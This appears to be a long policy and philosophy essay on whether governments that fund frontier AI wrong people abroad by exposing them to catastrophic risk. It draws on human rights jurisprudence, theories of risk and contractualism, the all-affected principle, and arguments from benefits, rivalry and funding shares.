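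The approach that applies depends on the treaties a state has joined, which is a serious obstacle for claims over frontier AI. The United States has ratified neither the American Convention nor the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a state to protect individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The American government reads this as two conditions that must both be met, so in its view the Covenant does not protect people abroad. The International Court of Justice took the opposite view in its 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier in the West Bank. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not joined.

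The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, went further than the International Court of Justice. In General Comment 36, its 2018 statement on the right to life, it wrote that states must control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. This is the most helpful statement for a foreign victim of American AI, but the United States does not accept the Committee's interpretation.

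### The argument that states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest case that human rights law already requires governments to deal with the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI poses a threat to human life that is too serious to ignore, although nobody knows how likely it is.
2. Precaution is a general principle of law, so this uncertainty does not excuse inaction.
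3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from such threats, including those created by private companies.
4. States must therefore regulate AI.

They base the first premise partly on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That is too weak, because almost every activity carries some risk. Recent estimates and incidents provide better support, but none of the three bodies has assessed them.

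The European Court might be the hardest to persuade. When someone complains that the police failed to protect them from an attacker, it asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. In 1997 it rejected a complaint from people who wanted a court to review the licence of a nearby Swiss nuclear power station, because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. But the court has been less strict in cases about dangerous activities that threaten the public at large, such as the rubbish tip in Istanbul or a reservoir above a town. Much would depend on whether it treated training a frontier model as such an activity. The Committee on the Rights of the Child would ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and the Inter-American Court would ask whether it was significant and causally linked to the state's territory.

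Whether precaution is a general principle is disputed, but the argument may not need it to be one. The Inter-American Court has held that states must act with precaution to protect the right to life from serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Court relied on precaution when it ruled against Romania because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks of a gold-processing plant that had spilled cyanide, or informed the public. In *Sacchi*, the Committee on the Rights of the Child mentioned the principle only in a footnote. The two courts would probably accept some form of this premise, although both were ruling on environmental harm.

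All three would accept the third premise, since the duty to protect life from private companies is well established. It is less clear how far ahead a state must look. Druzin and colleagues argue that a threat need not be imminent, citing a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. A government could also argue that there is still time to protect people from AI, though with less confidence, since nobody can reliably forecast when the danger will arrive.

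If the premises hold, states would have to regulate AI as the European Court requires for dangerous activities, with rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. The Court leaves states some choice about how to regulate, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what form the rules for AI should take.

The argument protects people abroad only if they are within the regulating state's jurisdiction, which is a fourth premise. Druzin and colleagues base this premise mainly on the Inter-American Court's opinion, which they say "clearly" covers any threat to life that comes from a state's territory. That is too confident, because the Inter-American Court was writing about environmental damage and the Committee on the Rights of the Child about emissions, so both would have to extend their reasoning to AI. The European Court also rejected this premise for climate change, and Druzin and colleagues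 do not discuss that decision at this point in their argument.

The conclusion can hold without the fourth premise when the danger is worldwide. A model that could kill everyone on Earth threatens the people of the country where it is built, who are within that country's jurisdiction. Their right to life would be enough to require regulation, and foreigners would benefit without having a claim of their own. This argument does not cover the Nairobi patients if the model threatens only hospitals with old software and the host country's hospitals have replaced theirs.

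### What difference does paying make?

Under the Inter-American test, a state that hosts the work has jurisdiction because it controls the source of the harm, whether or not it also funds the work. The funding matters more when a court asks whether the state did enough to prevent the harm. As under the no-harm rule, a funding contract can give the state knowledge of the danger and another way to reduce it.

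A state that funds an AI system may also be more closely involved in its development. Druzin and colleagues point out that when state agents design the system themselves, the state is directly bound not to take life arbitrarily. A contract alone does not make a company's engineers state agents, but a government that ran the project could face this stricter duty.

The Inter-American test is much less useful against a foreign funder. Under the test, control lies with the state where the activity takes place or the state that has jurisdiction over it, and owning a tenth of the company through a sovereign fund doesn't let a state license or inspect the laboratory. A state that owned most of the company and directed its work would find it harder to deny control.

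In several cases, the European Court has treated financial support as part of the basis for jurisdiction abroad. In 2004, for example, it found that prisoners in Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova, were within Russia's jurisdiction because the separatist authorities survived thanks to Russia's military, economic, financial and political support. The money mattered because it sustained a government that held the victims in its prisons. An AI laboratory does not govern anyone in Kenya, so these cases do little to help the Nairobi patients.

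A state that funds a laboratory abroad still has jurisdiction over its own residents. They could argue that their government is spending public money on something that endangers their lives, as a German citizen argued about CERN. They would have to show a credible danger, which she failed to do.

### A duty to eight billion people

The European Court's main worry was that basing jurisdiction on control over the source of emissions would give states unlimited duties. Nearly everything a modern economy does produces emissions, and the emissions affect everyone. Under that rule, a Norwegian farmer's tractor could give someone in Peru a claim against Norway. States that joined a European treaty in the 1950s did not expect this, and they might reasonably want to know in advance whose rights they have to protect.

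Governments also seem reluctant to accept duties to foreign individuals. After the 2025 climate opinion, the UN General Assembly affirmed that a state continues to exist even if the sea covers its land. But Pelliconi (2026) observes in *Protecting States, Not People* that states were less willing to accept obligations to people displaced by climate change.

Defenders of the source test reply that a state's control limits its responsibility, since it answers only for harm caused by activities it can regulate. The Inter-American Court added that "not every negative impact" makes a state responsible, and that other states' sovereignty limits what a country must do for human rights around the world. So Kenya's government, rather than the host state's, would still have to run Kenya's hospitals.

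This answers only part of the objection, because control limits which states owe the duty but not how many people they owe it to. One laboratory could still put its host state under a duty to everyone alive. But the cost of preventing harm does not grow with the number of people protected, unlike the cost of providing schools or medicine. A government has to make a laboratory secure its model only once, whether the model endangers a thousand people or eight billion. The source test would also cover far fewer activities for frontier AI than for climate change, since only a few laboratories train frontier models.

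The number of possible claims would remain a problem after a disaster, when millions of people might seek compensation. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European network of national human rights institutions suggested two ways to narrow the duty. The court could protect only people in countries that belong to the Convention, which would exclude Kenyans, or it could require states only to follow certain procedures, such as assessing the effects abroad of the emissions they control. The second option is more promising for AI, because a host state could assess how a new model might affect people in Kenya without accepting that each of them could sue if something went wrong.

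## Is it wrong in itself to expose foreigners to risk?

The families in Nairobi may have no legal claim against the government that paid for the AI model, but that government could still have wronged them. The moral argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People in other countries have a claim not to be harmed.
2. That claim extends to serious risks that someone imposes on them without their consent or an adequate justification.
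3. Borders do not weaken the claim.
4. Some state-funded AI imposes such risks on people in other countries.
5. A government that funds such AI therefore wrongs those people, even if no disaster ever happens.

A *claim* here is something a particular person holds against the government, and a government that ignores it wrongs that person. A person can suffer a loss without being wronged, as when a shopkeeper loses customers to a better shop. Claims are also not absolute, since the police may shoot an attacker to save his victims. Hardly anyone rejects the first premise when claims are understood this way. The other premises need more argument, although philosophers disagree less about borders than one might expect.

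### What governments owe to people abroad

*Cosmopolitanism* is the view that every person is of equal moral concern, whatever their nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* describes how cosmopolitans derive the duties of states from what individuals owe one another. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, repeated his 1972 claim that it makes no moral difference whether the person I help lives ten yards or ten thousand miles away. He allowed that distance can matter indirectly, because a donor may be less sure that the help will arrive. That exception does not reduce a government's responsibility for an epidemic, because epidemics spread to distant countries on their own.

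Other cosmopolitans have written about harm more directly. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge argued that rich countries don't just fail to help the poor but harm them, by imposing economic rules that foreseeably keep people in poverty. Many critics dispute his account of what causes poverty, but an AI model that shut down a hospital would be a much plainer case of harm. Simon Caney, writing about climate change, defended a human right not to have other people create serious threats to one's health, which already covers some risks. Andrew Linklater, a scholar of international relations, studied what he called cosmopolitan harm conventions, which are rules that protect individuals from cruelty and unnecessary suffering whichever state they belong to.

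Their opponents think that the most demanding duties of justice hold only among people who share a state. The best-known version of this view is in Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so they can demand that it justify the inequalities those laws produce. No world government does this to everyone, so on this view Americans and Kenyans do not owe each other equal shares. But Nagel accepts humanitarian duties towards every person, including the protection of basic rights. As *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains, duties of equality depend on how one citizen's share compares with another's, while humanitarian duties set a minimum that everyone should reach.

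John Rawls also rejected a worldwide principle for sharing wealth. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he listed the duty not to injure others among the natural duties, which people owe one another whether or not they live under the same institutions. David Miller defends special duties to fellow citizens, but in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) he argued that basic human rights set a minimum owed to people everywhere. All three can therefore approve of a government that builds hospitals only at home, but none of them permits it to endanger people abroad.

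This supports the third premise, though perhaps only in part. Someone who accepts that foreigners have a claim can still favour fellow citizens when deciding whether a justification is adequate. Suppose a model would speed up cancer treatment for Americans but expose everyone on Earth to a small danger. A cosmopolitan would count each life equally, but a defender of national loyalty might give the American patients extra weight.

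The argument still works with a weaker premise, that a government must protect foreigners at least as carefully as it protects its own people from the same danger. The Swiss court that ruled on the shooting range near a cantonal border took a similar view. Even a committed nationalist would struggle to defend the opposite rule, which would let a government fund a test abroad that it considered too dangerous to allow near its own cities.

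### Can a risk wrong someone who is never hurt?

Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a driver, Beth, who gets into her car drunk and narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Philosophers call this a *pure risk* because the harm does not happen. Beth clearly behaved badly, and on several plausible theories she wronged Adam in particular. A government that funds a reckless AI project and gets lucky is in much the same position as Beth.

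It is harder to explain what Adam could complain about. Claire Finkelstein argues that a risk makes people worse off because they prefer not to face it. But Beth could certainly wrong a newborn baby, who has no preferences about risk. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, appeals instead to autonomy, meaning a person's ability to shape their life by choosing among worthwhile options. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. If someone hides a trap on one of the paths to your house, you have one fewer safe path, even if you take another and never learn about the trap. Oberdiek concedes that some risks take away no worthwhile options. A trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who spends their working life in a city.

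A review on the legal website Jotwell objects that Oberdiek's trap is only a metaphor. In some cases, imposing a risk leaves the victim with just as many choices as before and only makes a bad result more likely. This seems true of a Kenyan farmer, who can plant, sell and travel just as she could before a foreign laboratory started training a dangerous model. Oberdiek's defenders could reply that she can no longer do any of these things safely, because the danger is worldwide and she cannot avoid it. This reply is plausible if the danger is grave, but much less so if the chance of harm is one in a billion.

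Sceptics think only the harm matters. If Adam gets home safely and never hears about Beth, his life has gone just as it would have without her. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has similarly argued that a risk of harm is not itself a harm. A sceptic can still object to the fear a risk causes and to what people spend on protecting themselves. If Kenyan hospitals have to replace their servers because of a foreign AI model, they have suffered a loss.

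English judges dealt with a related question in the 1980s. A boy called Stephen Hotson injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. He was left with a permanent disability that prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages for the lost chance. In 1987 the House of Lords overturned the award, because the fall had more probably than not made the disability inevitable. The decision is about proving causation and does not settle whether exposing someone to risk is wrong in itself, but the two rulings show that sensible people can value a lost chance very differently.

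The disagreement between Oberdiek and the sceptics makes little difference to a government that has not yet decided what to fund. It cannot know whether a project will cause harm, so even a sceptic would tell it to treat possible deaths as a reason against the project. The two sides disagree about whether foreigners who were put at risk but not harmed have a complaint afterwards. Oberdiek thinks they may, and perhaps a claim to an apology as well. A strict sceptic thinks they have no complaint, and so rejects the last clause of the conclusion.

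Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, avoids this disagreement by starting from a right instead of a harm. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless something outweighs that right. Without exceptions, the right would forbid driving, flying and most building work, so Hansson allows exposure that is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Under such a system, which excludes drunk driving, Adam accepts some danger from other drivers because he benefits from the roads and because other people accept the same danger when he drives.

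International aviation roughly meets Hansson's condition, since Kenyan aircraft fly over other countries and foreign aircraft fly over Kenya. Frontier AI meets it less easily, because Kenya's laboratories do not expose Americans to a comparable danger and most countries take no part in discussions about managing the risk from AI. The system might still be fair if the people who bear the risk received enough of the benefit, which depends on what AI delivers and to whom. Hansson's condition seems the most useful of the tests for a government, because it does not require a theory of harm and it identifies something the government could change.

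Consent cannot be the only standard. If a project needed the agreement of everyone it might endanger, a single refusal would stop it. The second premise therefore allows an adequate justification as an alternative to consent.

### Does state-funded AI impose such a risk?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, collects some evidence for the fourth premise. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. In that year's AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Such a proposal naturally quotes people who are worried, but even the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 830.

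The premise is about particular projects, such as training a new frontier model with public money. Suppose, for illustration, that one such run accounts for a thousandth of the sceptics' figure, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Each person alive would then have slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of that run. Whether this risk is serious depends on whether one considers each person separately or everyone together.

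### One chance in a million, eight billion times

Drivers accept roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death on a journey of a few hundred miles on safe roads, and few people would cancel a trip because of it. But if all 8 billion people face that chance, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and a government that knowingly caused 8,000 deaths would need a strong justification. The word "risk" can refer to either the one-in-a-million chance or the 8,000 expected deaths. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical meanings of the word, including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value.

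*Contractualism* is the philosophical theory that has the most trouble with this. T. M. Scanlon set it out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. People can object only on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints cannot combine to outweigh one person's large complaint. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match, where rescuing him from painful electric shocks would interrupt the broadcast. The theory requires rescuing him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his.

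Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extends this theory to risk by considering each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of two vaccines. The first would certainly save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so about 1,000 children would die. Frick defends choosing the second because a caring parent deciding for one child would choose it too. If it gives every child better prospects, it is hard to say which child the government has treated unfairly.

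This argument is persuasive for vaccines, where each child faces the danger for the sake of his or her own recovery. But many AI projects would also endanger people who don't stand to benefit. Suppose a government can fund a model that would give 1,000 patients at home an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving their illness, but would expose everyone alive to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the government refuses, each patient loses a chance of survival a thousand times larger than the one any foreigner would lose if it agreed. A government that compared only the strongest complaint on each side would therefore fund the model, even though the project would, on average, save one life and kill 8,000 people.

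*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes a similar choice with a smaller difference in the totals. Officials have to release a hazardous substance in either Florida or California. If they release it in Florida, a man called Bob Johnson would lose a leg. If they release it in California, 40 million people would each face a small risk of death. If that risk were 1 in 40 million, Bob would have by far the strongest complaint before the release, but sparing his leg would cause one death on average.

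Critics of Frick's *ex ante* (beforehand) approach therefore prefer an *ex post* (afterwards) one, which considers how people's lives could actually turn out. According to Zameska, the ex post approach requires people to consider the full value of an outcome, however improbable it is. That would protect the unlucky Californian, but it would also make ordinary life very difficult, because an aircraft can always fall on someone who gained nothing from the flight. Some philosophers avoid this problem by discounting a death according to the chance that anyone at all will suffer it.

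Discounting in this way has a strange result for catastrophes. Three projects could give every person the same one-in-a-million chance of death, provided that everyone is equally exposed:

| What the project might cause | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate accidents | Almost certain | About 8,000 |
| A pandemic that kills 1 per cent of humanity | 1 in 10,000 | 80 million |
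| Human extinction | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion |

On Frick's approach, the three risks are equally acceptable to each person, because each person's own prospects are the same under all three. If we discount by the chance that anyone dies, the separate accidents are the hardest to justify and extinction is the easiest, because extinction will almost certainly not happen. Most people would find it odd to prefer a gamble with humanity's survival for that reason. Neither method takes into account that nobody would be left to recover.

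Contractualists have drawn similar conclusions about charity. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that on this theory people should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, before funding efforts to reduce existential risk. The nets are very likely to help identifiable people a great deal, while any particular future person is extremely unlikely to ever exist and so has an extremely weak claim. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* also finds contractualism largely incompatible with giving priority to the far future. Both papers are mainly about whom to help, and a government that creates a danger is in a different position from a donor who declines to remove one. But they do show that a theory built on separate complaints gives little weight to the loss of everyone who might have lived.

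A reader who commented on *If contractualism, then AMF* made a simpler objection to contractualism. Suppose curing one woman, Mary, of a fatal disease would cost $1 billion. Each of 330 million Americans would have to pay about $3, and none of them could complain about that as strongly as Mary could about dying. The theory would seem to require the payment, even though the same money could save far more people.

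A government should probably use both tests. Frick's test is a good way to check whether the government is sacrificing a particular person or group, such as patients in countries with old hospital software, whose chance of death may be far higher than one in a million. But the test cannot show that a gamble is acceptable as a whole. Governments already use totals to decide how much to spend on safer roads, and they have no good reason to stop doing so when the deaths might happen abroad. They should also consider the combined risk of all the projects they fund.

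### Should foreigners have a vote?

Citizens rarely consent to particular risks, but unlike foreigners, they can vote against the government that imposes them. Some philosophers think foreigners should be able to vote too. The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI, arguing that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected. The paper focuses mainly on citizens and communities, but its reasoning does not obviously exclude foreigners.

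The all-affected principle is difficult to apply because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers people who are actually, probably or only possibly affected. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, chose the widest reading, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, though he did not think this was practicable. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include only those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. That would exclude foreigners from most votes on school budgets but probably include them in a decision to finance a frontier model, because a worldwide catastrophe is at least a foreseeable possibility.

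Goodin's later paper *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because their dealings with one another were more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain than their dealings with strangers. Now that people far away can affect one another just as strongly, he thinks the same reasons support extending the vote to them. A possible AI catastrophe fits this argument only partly, because its effect would be as deep as any could be but it would happen only once, if at all. Goodin does accept that a single unlikely encounter, such as a visit to an oncologist, can matter more than many regular ones.

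He would add a higher level of government with limited powers, where everyone would have one vote on matters that cross borders. Local questions would stay local, and he does not propose that Kenyans vote in American elections. He thinks equal votes make sense only if that body decides a wide range of matters, so that people with little at stake in one have more at stake in another. A world assembly that dealt only with AI would therefore have to consider whether countries with fragile hospitals or power grids should have more votes than others.

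Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, denies that having an interest in a decision gives someone a right to take part in it. In one of his examples, the employees of firms competing for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake, but nobody thinks they should help choose the winner. People outside the group making a decision can generally demand only that it give their interests "due consideration". Sometimes their interests are important enough that the group must consult them, and in fewer cases still they should have a place in the deciding body.

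The contract example applies less well to people whom the contract might kill. Giving employees a say would bias a choice that ought to be impartial, whereas giving foreigners a say would bring up a danger that officials might otherwise ignore. Miller discusses the favorite case of supporters of the all-affected principle, a nuclear power station near another country's border. He thinks other principles can explain why the case is troubling, and the right to due consideration is an obvious one.

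Miller's other arguments are stronger. Democracy needs political equality and enough solidarity that people who lose one vote will accept the result, expecting to win others. A new electorate for each decision would have neither. Miller also warns that adding outsiders may not help them if they remain a minority. On frontier AI, they would instead be a large majority. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a worldwide vote on American AI spending would let the other 96 per cent decide how to use American taxes. A right not to be endangered does not seem to include that much power.

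### What representation could mean in a spending decision

The two sides disagree less about practical measures than about who should have a vote. Boudou's *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle* argues that the principle should lead to realistic forms of participation and representation across borders, rather than a single world electorate. Miller's right to consultation could require something similar.

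The Espoo Convention of 1991, a mainly European treaty, already covers projects, such as power stations, that may cause serious environmental damage across a border. The state planning the project must give people in the affected areas abroad an opportunity to take part in the assessment equivalent to that of its own public. They can comment and object, but they have no vote. The treaty does not cover AI contracts, but a ministry could follow the same procedure before it finances a frontier model, by inviting comments from abroad on its risk assessment and explaining in writing how it has dealt with the main objections.

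Few farmers in Kenya would read a procurement notice from Washington, so someone would have to speak for them. Their government could do so, but it may represent them poorly if it hopes the same laboratory will build a data centre in its capital. A regional organisation such as the African Union could also speak for them, and could share the cost of experts among its members. Another option is for the funding state to appoint an official to argue for people abroad. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, whose job is to defend people who cannot vote because they have not been born. An official for foreigners would have a similar job, but could ask them what they wanted.

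For classified military contracts, an official with a security clearance may be the only workable option. The official would need to see the safety tests and speak to ministers before they sign, and should not work for the department that wants the model. A seat on the deciding body would be easier to justify where several states run a laboratory together, as at CERN. Even there, only member states can vote, which excludes countries that share the danger without helping to fund the laboratory.

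None of these arrangements would amount to consent. A ministry that listened carefully to Kenya's objections, answered them and signed the contract anyway would still need to show that it had a good enough reason to impose the risk.

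## Can benefits, rivalry or a small share of the funding excuse the risk?

A funding state could give three reasons for exposing people in a country like Kenya, which has no frontier laboratory, to the risk. It could say that Kenyans will benefit from the technology too, that a rival would otherwise build it less safely, and that the state's money is a tiny part of the laboratory's income. These are moral arguments, and no court has ruled on any of them for AI.

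### Medicine, growth and protection

Benefits can be a strong argument for accepting the risk. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a frontier model brought an effective cure forward by one month, it would save about 50,000 lives. That is several times the 8,000 expected deaths from a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. But the benefit is also uncertain. If the model had only a 1 in 10 chance of speeding up the cure, it would save 5,000 lives on average, which is fewer than the expected deaths.

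The government can also count only the benefits that the dangerous part of the project adds. If a narrower model trained on biological data would find the same drug, the drug doesn't justify building a general-purpose agent that can break into computer networks.

Benefits from publicly funded technology don't always reach the people who share the risk. The United States built the GPS satellites for its armed forces, and anyone in the world can now use them for free. Covid vaccines were distributed less evenly. Rich countries had paid for much of the research and ordered most of the early doses, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

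Access to a frontier model can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. While these temporary restrictions lasted, a Kenyan hospital that relied on one of the models would have lost the benefit but still faced any danger from the laboratory's work. Military protection is even harder to share, because a model that helps to defend Japan may do nothing for Kenya.

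Even if the benefits arrive, they may not justify imposing a risk without consent. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from an aircraft to islanders he cannot reach any other way. One bar breaks a man's arm. The gold may leave the injured man better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint. He would have no complaint against a rescuer who broke his arm while pulling him, unconscious, out of danger. In her view, people may impose a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, but not merely to provide a benefit.

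By that standard, a malaria cure is a better justification than faster economic growth, at least when growth would not itself prevent serious harm. But even the medical case is weaker than the rescue, because the model would also endanger people whom the cure would not save. The funding state can also ask Kenya's government for consent, whereas the rescuer could not ask the unconscious man.

Suppose the funding state agreed by treaty to guarantee Kenyan hospitals access to the model, pay to replace their old servers and give Kenya a share of the revenue. This would largely meet Hansson's condition that a system of risks should work to the advantage of the people exposed. Kenya's signature would also be some evidence of consent. But only the new servers would make anyone safer, and a share of the revenue cannot compensate people killed in the catastrophe. Sharing could therefore be enough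 to justify a risk that is already low, but it would not excuse a state that had left out a cheap precaution.

Some of the people selling AI would not accept a catastrophic risk in return for its benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that even a small risk of AI running catastrophically out of control was not "remotely acceptable", according to The Irish Times.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

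A minister who points to a rival may be claiming either that their own state's restraint would change nothing or that their state's lead makes everyone safer.

To claim that restraint would change nothing, the government needs evidence that someone else would build an equally capable model about as soon and with at least as much danger. Evidence that a buyer can replace a supplier doesn't show this. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Within months the Pentagon had agreements with seven of them. But a foreign rival that uses American chips or learns from American research might slow down if the American work did.

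The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the moral side of this claim in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He used an example from his earlier work in which two men shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot leaves the victim worse off than he would have been without it, so if only consequences matter, it is hard to say what either man did wrong.

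Parfit's answer depends on what each person can expect of the others. In some cases, holding back alone does no harm, and it does good if enough others also hold back. Everyone should then hold back if there is any chance that enough others will. In other cases, holding back alone makes things worse, so each person needs to know what the others will do. Parfit compared the first kind of case to a flat valley, where a step towards higher ground loses no height, and the second to a lower peak, where one person's step leads downhill and the group can reach the summit only by moving together.

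If two states racing each other are equally careless, each should stop. If the rival is more careless and would take the lead, stopping alone may make things worse, even though it would be better if both stopped. AI companies seem to think they are in this second position. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that judgment. Yet Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have all backed a coordinated slowdown, so it is not safe to assume that nobody else would stop.

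A government that believes it is on the lower peak has a reason to continue for now and an equally strong reason to seek an agreement. Unlike a company, it can negotiate with other governments. If it refuses to discuss any verifiable limit, it helps sustain the rivalry it uses as an excuse.

### Does leading lower the total risk?

The claim that leadership reduces danger is more ambitious, because it is not enough for the leader's own model to be safer. Suppose a rival's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the funding state's model is half as dangerous. If the two risks are independent, the total depends on how the rival reacts:

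| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only the rival builds its model | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both build, and the rival carries on as before | About 1 in 670 |
| Both build, and the rival hurries, doubling its own risk | About 1 in 400 |
| Both build, and the rival copies the leader's safeguards | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The funding state builds, and the rival gives up | 1 in 2,000 |

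Building a safer model alongside a rival's dangerous one increases the total risk unless it changes what the rival does. In this example, even persuading the rival to copy every safeguard would only return the total risk to its original level. The funding state could still argue that its model would defend other countries against the rival's, for instance by finding and repairing flaws in their software, but it would have to show that this protection reached them in time.

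So the government needs comparative tests showing that its laboratory is safer than the rival's, and evidence that the rival slows down, gives up or becomes more careful as a result. Evidence of the rival's reaction is much harder to get. Good test results for American models don't show whether Chinese models are safe, or how Chinese officials react to an American lead.

### Neutral countries and the bomb

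Nuclear deterrence also exposes neutral populations to risk for the security of others. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Most would starve, many in countries that no bomb had hit, because soot in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

Defenders of nuclear deterrence make both rivalry claims, arguing that a state that disarmed alone would leave its enemy with a monopoly, and that fear of retaliation has helped prevent a direct war between the great powers since 1945. Their critics answer that luck may have played a large part. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

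The nuclear powers did offer something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but many came to think that the nuclear powers had not kept their side of the bargain, and in 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning the weapons. Accepting the earlier treaty therefore did not mean accepting the risk indefinitely, and countries outside the AI race have received less than that treaty offered.

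If neutral countries have a reason to tolerate a nuclear balance, they may have a similar reason to tolerate AI programmes that stop one power from dominating everyone else. But deterrence works on people who fear retaliation. A state may be able to deter a rival government from attacking with AI, but it can't deter the rival's engineers from making a mistake or rely on threats to restrain a system that has escaped their control. The better nuclear precedent for accidents is from the early 1960s, when American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks on their weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit its own.

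Nuclear deterrence is an uncertain standard of acceptable behaviour. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. States have lived with the nuclear danger for 80 years, but this does not show that anyone was entitled to impose it or that states should accept another danger from AI.

### A contract worth 0.3 per cent

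A government that can't justify the risk may still argue that it paid for very little of it. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. That makes about $33 billion in nine months, so $100 million would be less than 0.3 per cent of the full year's revenue.

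Anthropic earned $1,163 million in the first half of 2025, just before it won the contract. Six months of payments at the maximum rate would have been about 4.3 per cent of that. The share was smaller a year later because the company had grown 14-fold while the Pentagon's promise stayed the same size.

Parfit thought such percentages were the wrong measure. He argued that a person should count the difference they make, which can be much smaller or much larger than an equal share. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by working together. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Joining would give the fifth an equal share of the credit, 20 lives, but the four would have saved the miners anyway, and the other ten people would die.

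Small contributions can still be harmful. In another of Parfit's examples, many people could each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man only a drop, but together the pints relieve their thirst. Harms add up in the same way. If every driver in a city leaves a broken exhaust filter unrepaired because one car's fumes are too thin to notice, many people suffer.

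Some philosophers doubt that a harm nobody can feel is a harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore such effects, but found his arguments highly questionable, including the claim that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. The dispute matters less for risk, because small probabilities add up whether or not anyone feels them. If a laboratory's work causes 8,000 expected deaths and the risk rises in proportion to its revenue, a customer that provides 0.3 per cent of the revenue adds 24 expected deaths. A ministry that knowingly caused 24 deaths could not easily excuse them by pointing out that others had caused the rest.

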